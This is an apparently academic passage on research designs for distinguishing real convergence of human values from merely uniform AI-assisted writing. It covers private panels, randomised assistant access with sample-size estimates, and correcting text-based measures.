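**Uniform texts can hide lasting disagreement.** Suppose a hundred people apply to work for a charity and ask the same assistant to write a statement of their values. All the statements mention compassion and inclusion, but in private half of the applicants would put loyalty to their family ahead of helping strangers. Every measure of similarity would show strong convergence although nobody's values had changed. Applicants have always written what they think an employer wants to hear, so some of this uniformity would exist without AI. Choices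 that require applicants to give something up, such as how they divide real money between relatives and strangers, would be a better guide to their disagreement.

### Studies that could tell these cases apart

Researchers can tell the hard cases apart by measuring private attitudes and moral judgments separately from text. The table shows the results they would expect in each case if AI had the effect described and nothing else changed.

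| Case | Text | Private attitudes, without AI | Judgments on new issues, months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed complaint | New wording and reasons | Same complaint as before | Unchanged |
| Borrowed word | New word | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Neutral draft that the writer comes to believe | Neutral at once | Neutral only later | Could go either way |
| Varied texts, converging values | As varied as before | May stay varied | Rest on more similar standards |
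| Uniform texts, lasting disagreement | More alike | As varied as before | As varied as before |

**Panels that answer in private and without AI** would fill in the two right-hand columns. The same people would answer every few months, so a change in the results couldn't come from a change in who was answering. Respondents at home might paste in a chatbot's answers to open questions, so at least some interviews should take place in person or on a supervised device. Each round should include new dilemmas, because repeated ones partly test memory. Researchers would have to report the variance of the answers as well as the average. A panel alone can't establish that AI caused a change, because heavy AI users differ from other people in other ways too.

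**Randomised access over months** deals with that problem. Researchers could give a random half of participants a free subscription to an assistant and record what everyone uses, but many people in the other half will use AI anyway. Suppose 80% of the people with a free subscription use an assistant, against 50% of the others, and using it moves attitudes by 0.1 standard deviations. Average attitudes in the two halves would then differ by only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations. A study would need about 17,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, or about 6,000 if it adjusted for earlier answers that correlated at 0.8 with the later ones.

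Convergence is even harder to detect than a shift. If attitudes follow a bell curve, detecting a 5% difference in variance between two groups takes about 12,000 people in each, and more if some participants ignore their assignment. The eight-week field experiment had 3,160 people in total.

A cheaper design would randomly assign people who already use AI to assistants from different companies. After six months, researchers could test whether two people with the same assistant had become more alike than two people with different ones. This wouldn't detect an effect that all the assistants share, so it complements the comparison with people who use less AI. Assigning whole workplaces or school classes, as well as individuals, would help capture any effect that spreads through conversation.

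Pairing surveys with writing that is known to be AI-assisted or unaided would show how well text reflects people's values. *Borrowed or kept?* (2026) is a useful template. Participants wrote one essay unaided, a second with AI in one of three randomly assigned conditions, and a third without AI. Half of the participants got the two main topics, banning private cars from city centres and a four-day working week, in reverse order, so that differences between the topics would not bias the comparison. The study assessed the quality of people's reasoning, but the same sequence could track their opinions if researchers also asked them to rate their views privately before the first essay, after the last one and again some months later.

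Researchers could use such data to correct results from public texts that they can't trace. Suppose a one-point difference between two people's private attitudes appears as a difference of 0.8 points in what they write unaided, but only 0.4 points in what they write with AI. If everyone switched to AI, the variance in texts that comes from attitudes would fall by three quarters, because (0.4/0.8)² = 0.25, even if nobody changed their mind. An analyst who knew both figures could subtract this effect before looking for real convergence. Researchers would need to update the figures regularly, since both would change with the models and with how carefully people edit the models' output.
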